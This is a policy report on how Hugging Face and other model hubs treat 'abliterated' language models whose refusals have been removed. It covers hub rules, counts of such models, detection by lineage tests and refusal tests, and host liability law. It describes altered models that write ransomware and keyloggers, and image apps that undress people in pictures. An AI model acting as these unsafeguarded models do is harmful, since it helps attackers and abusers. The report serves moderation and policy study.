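The coalition says the bureau's estimate comes to $39 per review. This would add less than 1 percent to the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3. But at the $2 per GPU hour implied by Anthropic's figures, the two-minute job on a small model costs about seven cents, so the check would cost more than 500 times as much as the computing. A free service would have no payment from which to recover the cost of the check.

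A host could limit the burden by asking for identity documents only above a certain level of spending or number of chips. It would then have a name for anyone renting enough computing power to alter the most capable open-weight models, while students could still use a single GPU without showing a passport. People altering small models would also avoid the check, as those who use their own computers at home already do.

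## What model hubs forbid and what they remove

People who alter small models at home can avoid identity checks, but if they want to share the result, they will probably use a model hub. Hugging Face, the largest hub, has more than 3 million models and broad powers to remove them. But its rules on hacking depend on what a model is designed for, so it is unclear how they apply to a model that has only been changed to stop refusing requests.

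### Hugging Face's content policy

The policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded no change to it between May and October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces most of the bans, which cover harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, anything sexual involving minors, sexual content created without consent, privacy violations and intellectual property infringement.

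ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes two further bans on hacking-related content. Users may not upload content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", or content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face may act immediately on clear violations.

Before posting anything, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes this clause under Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere. Where it does apply, someone uploading a language model with its refusals removed would have trouble complying, since the removal makes this kind of misuse easier.

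According to ConductAtlas, the policy also lets Hugging Face moderate content outside these categories as machine learning develops. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it has a concern, and to close an account with or without cause. It could therefore take down every altered model without writing a new rule. However, in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the policy, Hugging Face said it preferred to let users and authors resolve disputes, "intervening only when necessary".

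The policy describes enforcement as a response to reports. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a user who reports a model chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. The uploader can answer there, and others can follow the dispute. But having to accuse someone in public may deter people from reporting, and the discussion can draw attention to a dangerous model before anyone at the company has looked at it.

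After reviewing a report, Hugging Face can ask the uploader to change the content, lower its ranking, add a warning, restrict interactions, remove the content or close the account, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Uploaders who disagree can send the company a complaint with their evidence. If that fails, they can go to a dispute settlement body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Hugging Face commits to taking part in good faith, ConductAtlas notes. The policy sets no deadline for resolving a complaint.

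### Attack tools and models that no longer refuse

Two people could upload the same altered model, one advertising it as a tool for breaking into company networks and the other as a model that answers every question. The ban on content designed to gain unauthorized access clearly covers the first upload but may not cover the second, even though both copies would write the same malware on request.

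The ban on content that "attempts to" generate malicious code is also unclear about abliterated models, because a language model writes malware only when someone asks for it. Read broadly, the ban could cover almost any capable coding model, since fixing a security flaw takes much the same skills as exploiting it. If the ban covers only files that carry malware or exist to produce it, most abliterated models would be allowed.

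Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code through a partnership with the security company Protect AI. Users can see the results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The scan protects the person downloading the file, but a model can pass it and still help that person attack somebody else. Whether a hub could automatically detect that a model has lost its refusals is a separate technical question.

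GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, also hosts software for removing safeguards. It bans projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. That wording is broader than Hugging Face's "designed to", but it applies to only three kinds of material. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its developers configure and market it.

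GitHub is much more permissive about hacking. It allows dual-use security content, which can serve both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people post it with good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict such content to disrupt an attack or malware campaign already under way. A safeguard-removal tool with many lawful users would probably stay up under this rule, even if some criminals also used it.

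Civitai, a hub for image models, chose a rule that depends less on intent. In May 2025 it announced a ban on models that depict real people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the decision in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, since it would remove all 35,000 deepfake models in the institute's study. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, and users soon copied thousands of the models to Hugging Face.

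A moderator can often tell whether a model depicts a real person without knowing why somebody made it. The equivalent rule for language models would ban any model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. This rule would be clearer than Hugging Face's present policy, but it would ban models that people share to study refusals or test their own networks. Hugging Face would have to decide whether those uses are worth the risk of leaving the models public.

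### How many altered models there are

The published counts all rely on labels that uploaders choose.

| Date | Label or search terms | Number on Hugging Face | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Abliterated | About 600 | NPR |
| Late May 2026 | Abliterated | Over 6,000 | NPR |
| July 2026 | Abliterated, uncensored, or the name of a popular removal tool | Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |

The two NPR figures count models with the same label and suggest tenfold growth in about two years. Some of that growth may reflect a change in vocabulary, because the word "abliterated" was new in 2024 and people had previously called such models something else. The July figure, from Stokel-Walker, covers more labels, so the extra 500 models are not evidence of growth since May.

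A fourth count is higher than the last two, though older. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Future Internet*, found 8,608 repositories (the pages on which people publish models) by searching names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms. These included "unlock" and "role-play" as well as "uncensored" and "abliterated". A model made for role-playing games may still refuse harmful requests, so a search this wide also picks up models whose safeguards nobody removed.

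All these methods miss altered models that uploaders don't label. They can also count one model several times, since people often republish a model in compressed versions that fit on a home computer. More than half the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a file format designed for such computers. The true number of distinct altered models could therefore be higher or lower than any published figure.

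The study also tested whether the labels were accurate by putting unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation, to 20 altered models and to unaltered ones for comparison. The altered models complied with an average of 80.0 percent of requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2 percent. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion. The label was therefore a useful clue in this sample, but the study tested only 20 of the 8,608 models, and because 80 percent is an average, some of the 20 may still have refused many requests.

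Models from the top 5 percent of uploaders accounted for over 60 percent of downloads. A hub that wanted to limit the spread of altered models could therefore start with a fairly small number of accounts. Download counts are only a rough guide to how many people use a model, though, because one person may download it repeatedly and Hugging Face hides the figures for some repositories.

The study covered only Hugging Face. According to the study, Hugging Face is the main source of uncensored models, and alternatives such as Civitai, GitHub and ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese model hub, are used far less for this purpose. The study also reports that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. This could make removal there more consistent, but people in China who want such a model may also look for it elsewhere.

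Labelled models made up roughly one in 450 of the models on Hugging Face in July 2026. Reviewing all 6,500 for ten minutes each would take one moderator about 1,080 hours, or half a year's work. A company of Hugging Face's size could afford that, but deciding which models the moderator should remove would be harder.

### The October 2026 removal

In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. According to Stokel-Walker, the same uploader still had several other models on the site in November marketed as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another altered GLM-5.3. If those had been the only ones left, the decision would have made sense, because the company would have removed a model advertised as an attack tool and kept those altered only to stop refusing requests.

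But other uploaders' models stayed up with equally explicit descriptions. One was an altered GLM-5.3 described as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed to have tested it by having it produce working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

The simplest explanation is that someone reported the first model and nobody reported the rest, which would fit a policy that relies on reports. Hugging Face may also have known something about the first uploader that it did not publish. Or it may have decided that the word "offensive" was not enough by itself, since companies hire offensive security specialists to attack their own systems. Without an explanation from Hugging Face, uploaders can't tell which words or features are forbidden, and a rule applied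 mainly to marketing gives them a reason to change a model's description but not its weights.

Hugging Face's removals have looked inconsistent before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up models that did essentially the same for Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the company's rule against impersonation without consent, which would seem to apply to the Biden models as well.

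Hugging Face clearly forbids sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site, many with explicit file names, for making pornographic images of female celebrities. The ban should have made these models easier to police than abliterated language models.

### Image apps hosted on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also runs apps, called Spaces, that let people use a model in their browser without downloading it. The company has more control over these apps than over downloaded files because the apps stay on its machines. In July 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces that make or edit images and video. The audit is evidence of how Hugging Face moderates services it hosts, but it did not examine language models with their refusals removed, and an image model may never have had refusals.

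For their audit, *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent of these Spaces had code to check the output, and none had code to check the user's request or uploaded picture. The researchers then asked each of the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied with a single, plainly worded request.

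The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people used such apps for. They did not advertise the apps for sexual content, and the apps returned only an error message. In one week the apps received 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. The researchers classified 6.7 percent of the sexual requests, or about 53, as targeting a minor.

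The code review would miss a filter built into the model itself or applied by an outside service. The researchers acknowledge that their automated methods can misclassify, and they checked only a sample of the request classifications by hand. To protect privacy, they did not record accounts or internet addresses, so they cannot say how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, which would count as two requests. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people.

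Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because apps openly marketed for sexual images would attract more such requests. That is reasonable for those apps, but the figure may not hold for image-editing Spaces in general or for Hugging Face use as a whole. The result for the nine models is stronger evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, because it doesn't depend on who visited.

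The main source for Hugging Face's reply is a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan sent the company on July 30 (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards adopted by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it. The company had also reportedly said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. Hassan asked whether it had ever tried to do either and how many tools it had removed. She requested answers by August 20.

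The company has a point, since developers write their own code for each Space and there may be no single place to put a filter. But the company could require developers to add one before it runs their image-editing apps for free. It could also start with the most popular apps, as the auditors did, rather than with all 1.5 million Spaces. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content.

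### Options short of deletion

Hugging Face can act on an altered model without deleting it. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers reducing its visibility, asking the uploader to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access.

Restricting downloads, known as gating, is the most useful of these for a model with both lawful and criminal uses, but how well it works depends on what the gate requires. To download one of the altered GLM-5.3 models that remained in November, users had to accept conditions, which someone with bad intentions can do in seconds. A reviewer who checks each request, as in Hugging Face's GLM-5.3 cybersecurity programme, could ask about the applicant's employer or project. That takes staff time, and it would exclude some hobbyists and independent researchers who are curious but have no affiliation or project to cite.

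A developer's gate on an original model also does little once someone else can publish an altered copy. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that third parties who host a model may not require the log-in that its developer does, so people can download it without leaving the same record. To prevent this, Hugging Face would have to gate the copies itself. Starting with copies from the most downloaded uploaders would cover a large share of current downloads, at least until people moved to other accounts or sites.

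Warnings are easier to add but probably do less. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag shows visitors a message when they open the model's page, but they can click past it. Other users can propose the tag, though the model's author normally has to accept it. The tag suits material that people might not want to see. It is unlikely to deter someone looking for a model that never refuses, who may even take it as a recommendation.

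Ranking altered models lower would keep them out of the trending lists, where people come across them by chance. Hugging Face's content policy allows it to do this (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face may unrank Content*, 2026). Researchers with a direct link could still get the model, so a mistaken decision would do them little harm. The measure would have less effect on people who already know which model they want.

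Hugging Face could also store altered models but refuse to run them in free Spaces. Users would then need their own hardware or a rented GPU, which would mainly be an obstacle for models as large as GLM-5.3, since smaller ones can run on a laptop. Commercial services already seem reluctant to run altered models. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models.

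Critics of Hugging Face mostly object to how easy it makes access. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw this as different from distributing the results to everyone. This is a good argument for gating, since many people who could follow a download link would not manage to remove the safeguards themselves. The argument is weaker for small models, because free software has made removing their safeguards nearly as easy as downloading an altered model.

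Samuel Hunter, the counter-terrorism scientist, worries about encouragement as well as information. He told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully encourage users who talk about an attack, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. Someone like that may have little technical skill and act on impulse, so even a modest delay might help. NPR also reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. The claim is anecdotal, and there is no good measure of how often people use models this way or whether it helps them.

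Weidmann, the developer of a popular removal tool, says that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He is working to keep his software available in case hubs start to remove abliterated models. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose 2024 work abliteration is based on, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host them. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that hubs can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but warns that lawful and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once weights are public. That advice covers openly advertised attack tools but adds nothing to Hugging Face's policy on ordinary abliterated models.

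### NVIDIA's planned purchase

NVIDIA may soon have to make these decisions. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced on September 3 that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). It still needs regulators' approval, according to secwatch.observer's summary of NVIDIA's filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). There was no sign by early December that the deal had closed.

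Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder". Users will not have to run them on NVIDIA's chips. The promise reassures NVIDIA's rivals, but it does not cover how Hugging Face will treat a model that someone other than its builder has altered to remove its refusals.

NVIDIA could easily pay for more moderators. It also benefits commercially when open models are popular, since many people run them on its hardware, and its filing lists government restrictions on open-source models as a business risk. It might therefore remove the most notorious attack tools to prevent stricter laws, but leave most abliterated models online.

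## Whether altered models can be recognised automatically

Hugging Face mostly waits for someone to report a model. Websites that host photographs can detect known images of child abuse without a report, by comparing every upload with a list of images that specialists have identified. This is probably the most effective automatic check in content moderation, and a hub might hope to detect altered models the same way.

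### How websites match known images

The comparison relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. The same file always produces the same code. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, reduces the method to one question in *Separating fact from fiction*: "is this number in the database". If the hash is there, nobody at the website has to look at the picture to know what it shows.

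An exact hash finds only identical files. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) points out that resizing a picture or saving it in another format gives it a new hash, even if it looks the same. Perceptual hashes can still match such copies. A program converts the picture to a standard size, then calculates a code from visual features such as changes in brightness. Pictures that look alike get similar codes, and the website using the program decides how similar two codes must be to count as a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the most widely used such system.

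In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains a shared list of hashes. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025. Using the list is voluntary, but federal law requires US companies to report suspected abuse material once they become aware of it. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of child sexual exploitation in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos were unique, so matching saves much repeated work. These figures don't show how much material the companies missed, and matching can't find an image that isn't yet on the list.

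PhotoDNA's accuracy is less certain than its reputation suggests. The European Commission has put its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced that figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, which did not explain the calculation. They found different-looking pictures with nearly matching hashes after hashing between about 25,000 and 131,000 images, depending on how close a match they required. This does not mean one error per 25,000 uploads, because 25,000 pictures form about 300 million pairs, but a website that checks each upload against 12 million hashes also makes many comparisons. A person who opens the picture can at least recognise a false match immediately.

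### Why model files are harder to match

Image matching works so well for child abuse images partly because the law is settled. Possessing or sharing them is a crime in the United States with very few exceptions, so a website doesn't need to know why someone uploaded one. There is no such agreement about most other material. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, found shared databases for child abuse, terrorism and intimate images, but none for fraudulent advertisements or pictures promoting illegal drugs, although such databases would be technically feasible. Altered models are closer to the advertisements and drug pictures, since Hugging Face's rules don't make clear whether they are allowed.

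A hub would also need a verified list of altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows that someone could at least draft one. The company searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It identified 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026. Verifying these is harder than verifying images, because an analyst has to run each model and grade its answers rather than just look at it.

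10a Labs also found 8,164 compressed versions of the 3,471 originals, an average of 2.4 for each. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer. This changes almost the whole file, so a list of exact hashes for the originals would match none of the compressed versions. The hub could add their hashes too, but the next person to convert the model would produce another new file, usually without intending to hide anything.

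Exact hashes would still let a hub block re-uploads of a file it had removed. They take almost no computation to check and practically never produce a false match, so a hub that bans a model has little reason not to use them.

### Tracing a model's parent

Lineage tests are the closest equivalent to perceptual hashing for models. They estimate whether one model descends from another by looking for similarities that survive fine-tuning or compression.

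*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for identifying the parents of models on Hugging Face, where over 60 percent of models have no documented parent. The tool compares samples of a model's weights, taken from fixed positions, with stored samples from 37 well-known originals. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's samples stay close to its parent's. Two models trained separately have very different weights, even if they have the same number and size of layers.

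The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool that falsely matched 2 percent of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in nine chance of making no false matches in 107 independent comparisons.

It can also recognise compressed copies. On a scale where 1 means the sampled weights point in exactly the same direction, a heavily compressed model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Testing a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes and doesn't require a GPU. At that speed, 100 ordinary computers could test 3 million models in about six weeks, though larger models would take longer.

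Other methods have different weaknesses. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) separated descendants from unrelated models without error, but their main language-model test used models with only about 30 million parameters. Their score can show that two models share ancestry, but not which came first. It also treats a distilled model as unrelated to the model it was trained from scratch to imitate, because it inherits none of that model's weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive fine-tuning weakened some earlier weight-based fingerprints, and that its own method gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in the test.

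A model can be traced even without access to its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave pairs of models the same random prompts and checked whether they produced the same next token more often than unrelated models did. On more than 600 models, the method found 80 to 90 percent of true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it reported were correct. Heavy modification or deliberate masking can defeat it. A hub already has the weights, so this method would be more useful to a developer investigating a model that somebody else offers only through an API.

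### What parentage leaves open

A hub can know that a model descends from GLM-5.3 without knowing whether it refuses harmful requests. Somebody may have removed its refusals, trained it to write legal summaries or just compressed it. Bin Adil and Aamir found that heavy compression and light fine-tuning can change the weights by similar amounts, so their tool can't always distinguish the two. This complicates the detection of abliterated models, which may differ only slightly from their originals. Lineage is more useful for identifying which developer's licence applies and which original model to use for comparison.

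Even a reliable test of refusals would not show whether someone made a model for harm. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75 percent, which included general chatbots, cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

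One family of models powered 499 of the applications. Only 411 applications in the whole sample were explicitly malicious, so at least 88 of those using this family were not. The evidence of an application's purpose was in its code and description, and a hub that examined only the model's weights would have missed it.

### What malware scanners look for

Hubs already scan uploads for malware, but these scans look for malicious code rather than missing safeguards. Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. The main risk comes from pickle, a common format for saving Python data, which can store instructions as well as numbers. Opening a malicious pickle file could let an attacker steal the user's passwords before the user has run the model.

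Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time its owner uploads a change, and warns visitors about unsafe files (Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*). A separate scan lists the outside code that a pickle file would load and highlights anything suspicious, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as "not 100% foolproof". The company also displays results from other firms' scanners. JFrog's scanner checks any code it finds inside a weight file for signs of malicious use (Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*), and VirusTotal (2025) added its own results last October.

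Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face by April 2025 and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. Protect AI sells the scanner, and it counts any ability to run unexpected code as a risk, whatever the model's author intended.

Accuracy is more of a problem. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. Hugging Face gave a usable result for 8,859 files, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". In the paper's tests, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25 percent. The researchers' own scanner wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless files in a separate benchmark and caught all 92 malicious ones, so accuracy can be improved.

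In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) compared three other open-source scanners on files the researchers had built. One scanner made no mistakes but classified only half the files. Another classified all of them and caught every malicious one, but also flagged 60 of the 65 types of harmless file. It correctly detected features in the harmless files that an attacker could have used, but failed to recognise that these particular files were harmless.

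Malware scanners can't detect that a model's refusals have been removed, because they look for instructions that the computer will carry out when it opens the file. Refusals depend on the combined effect of many weights, and no single weight looks suspicious by itself. People can also save an abliterated model in safetensors, a format that stores only data, so a scanner would correctly report that the file is free of malicious code.

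### Testing refusals on upload

A hub would have to run a model to find out whether it still refuses harmful requests. It could give every new model the same kind of refusal test used on fine-tuned models, and flag any that complied with more than a certain share of the harmful requests.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tested 106 models with 55 requests, five from each of 11 categories. They counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, and two language models then rated how harmful the answers were. The 84 models the researchers had identified as uncensored complied with 69 percent of requests on average, compared with 23 percent for the other 22.

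The two groups differed much more on malware, where they answered 89 and 30 percent of requests, than on adult content, where they answered 40 and 15 percent. A hub that mainly tested sexual requests, as an ordinary content moderator might, would therefore find it harder to tell the groups apart.

A single threshold would also be unfair, because developers train their models to refuse different things. It makes more sense to compare each model with its parent. If the parent answers 23 percent of the requests and the new model answers 69 percent, somebody has probably weakened its refusals. If both answer 40 percent, the uploader has apparently left the refusals unchanged. The hub would have to compare against the developer's original release, because a copy of an altered model would show no change from its immediate parent. For the many models with no documented parent, the hub would need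 to run a lineage test first.

Fifty-five requests are enough to detect a change from 23 to 69 percent, but not a small one. If the results for each request are independent, chance could easily move the difference between two models by eight percentage points. To catch partial losses of safeguards, a hub would need several hundred requests, and it would then flag more people whose harmless fine-tuning had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. It would also have to keep some requests secret and replace them regularly, because people could easily prepare for a public test.

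### What it would cost to test everything

Lin and colleagues estimated that Hugging Face hosted 700,000 language models in June 2024. They considered it infeasible to test them all because each takes at least ten minutes to install. That is true for a university research group, but Hugging Face, which NVIDIA values at $12.9 billion, has more options.

Suppose a hub tests 3 million models, each test takes 10 minutes on one GPU, and a GPU costs $2 an hour. One pass would take

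3,000,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 500,000 GPU hours,

and cost $1 million. With 1,000 GPUs, the hub could finish in three weeks. Ten minutes is optimistic if installation alone takes that long, but even at half an hour per model the bill would be $3 million. Many of the 3 million are not language models at all, so the hub could skip them.

The estimate leaves out several other costs, which the table gives roughly. Owners update their models, and Protect AI's figures imply about 3.2 versions of each. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, and someone has to review the models that the test flags. The table's figures for very large models are assumptions, and its review time and hourly rate are the ones used earlier for fine-tuning jobs.

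| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 3 million models | 10 GPU-minutes each, $2 an hour | $1 million |
| Testing every version instead | 3.2 versions of each model | $3.2 million |
| 10,000 very large models | 16 GPUs for an hour each | $320,000 |
| Human review of 42,000 flags | 24 minutes each, $100 an hour | $1.7 million |

The last row assumes that about 12,000 of the 3 million models are altered, roughly the number of repositories 10a Labs found, and that the test catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Fewer than a third of the flags would then be correct because altered models, like harmful fine-tuning jobs, are rare. Human review would cost more than running the test once.

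The cost of closing other gaps is harder to estimate. To test an adapter, the hub would have to identify the right original model and run the two together. Customers may object to the hub running their private files. The hub could wait to test models until their owners make them public, but it would then miss any shared only within a private group.

Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to refuse requests, also complicate detection. Developers often publish them for others to build on. Lin and colleagues counted some of them as uncensored, including one with nearly 20 million downloads. A test with a fixed threshold might flag that model even though nobody had removed any safeguards from it. Comparing models with their parents would avoid this mistake, but it would also pass a base model that someone had fine-tuned to be helpful without training it to refuse. That model could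 help a criminal as readily as an abliterated one.

A hub could test only some of its models, though. At the same assumed price, testing the roughly 12,000 repositories that 10a Labs found would cost about $4,000. Lin and colleagues' method, which uses descriptions, training datasets and links between models, could find more candidates among models with less obvious names. Of the models it labelled uncensored, 98.9 percent were, compared with 82.6 percent for a keyword search. Those rates come from models whose descriptions made clear whether they were uncensored, so the method would probably do worse on models with no description. The hub could also test its 100,000 most downloaded models, whatever their labels, for another $33,000.

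## What the law requires of hosts

Hosts generally have no duty to search for unlawful material, but many lose their legal protection if they know about it and leave it up. A hub that tests its models will learn which ones no longer refuse harmful requests, and in some legal systems that knowledge affects its liability.

Neither US federal law nor EU law has a general ban on publishing a language model that answers every harmful request because the uploader removed its refusals. If someone complains to a hub about such a model, the hub's legal duties depend on what else the complainant can show and on whether the hub only stores the model or also runs it.

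### Broad immunity in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. According to the official text on govinfo, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. The immunity doesn't extend to federal crimes or intellectual property, so copyright has separate rules.

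A host keeps this protection even after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though a man had told it about false and damaging posts. The court reasoned that liability after a complaint would push websites to delete whatever anyone objected to. If the victim of a later crime sued a hub for publishing the altered model, the hub would probably be immune too, even if it had ignored the message about the model. The hub could also delete the model at little legal risk.

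The hub has a weaker claim to immunity under Section 230 if it runs the model. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. When a hosted app writes malware, the user supplies the prompt, the uploader supplies the weights and the hub supplies the computing. The hub could argue that it only provided a neutral tool. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230, but the Court's decision in that case did not settle the question. As of 2025, no federal appeals court had settled it either, and there was no known ruling on a host of altered weights.

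Training raises much the same question. A fine-tuning service runs its own code on the customer's data, so the finished weights are partly the service's work. A company that only rents out GPUs can more plausibly claim that everything on the machine came from the customer.

Even if a host lost the immunity, a plaintiff would still have to prove a legal wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that Islamic State supporters used their services. A hub that treats all uploads alike could rely on that decision, but less easily if it had promoted a model after a specific warning about it.

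Suppliers can still be sued. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against Google as well as the chatbot company Character.AI. She alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing for the chatbot. The parties settled in early 2026, before the court made a final ruling on a supplier's responsibility.

Section 230 has also become a less dependable way to end a lawsuit early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse Meta of designing products that harm young people. Someone suing a hub could likewise challenge the design of its rankings or one-click apps instead of the uploaded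 file. A small hub might run out of money before it could win such a case.

### Notice and takedown

Under Section 512, added to the US Copyright Act in 1998, a host does not owe damages for infringing files that its users store, provided it doesn't know about them or removes them "expeditiously" once it does. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and it can lose protection if it profits directly from infringement that it could control. It doesn't have to monitor uploads.

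The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes a similar approach to all illegal content. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what users store unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to act quickly. For damages claims, it is enough that the host is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor. Article 16 requires hosts to accept electronic reports from anyone, but a report gives a host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

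The table compares these two laws with the newer US rule on intimate images in U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

| | Section 512 | DSA | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can complain** | The copyright owner or an agent | Anyone | The person shown or a representative |
| **What the notice must contain** | The work, the location of the copy, a good-faith statement, a signature and contact details | Reasons why the material is illegal, its exact location, a good-faith statement and usually a name and email address | The location of the image, a good-faith statement that it is non-consensual, a signature and contact details |
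| **Deadline** | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously" once the host knows | 48 hours |
| **Uploader's reply** | Counter-notice; the host restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | The host must give reasons; larger platforms must also handle complaints | No procedure in the Act |
| **False notices** | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | Platforms suspend people who often send unfounded notices | No penalty in the Act |

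The complaint about the altered language model would probably fail under the DSA. Illegal content means information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through a related activity. A complaint that a model "no longer refuses" doesn't identify a broken law, even if a test shows that the model complies with 100 percent of requests.

A complaint about how the uploader presents the model could have a better chance. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the intentional distribution of computer programs "designed or adapted primarily" for certain hacking offences. That might cover the altered GLM-5.3 whose makers advertised its ability to produce ransomware. An abliterated model with the same abilities and a neutral description would probably not be covered, and it may not break Hugging Face's own rules either. It is also debatable whether a file of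 weights counts as a computer program. The complainant would need evidence of purpose, such as the model's description or the examples its uploader chose for training.

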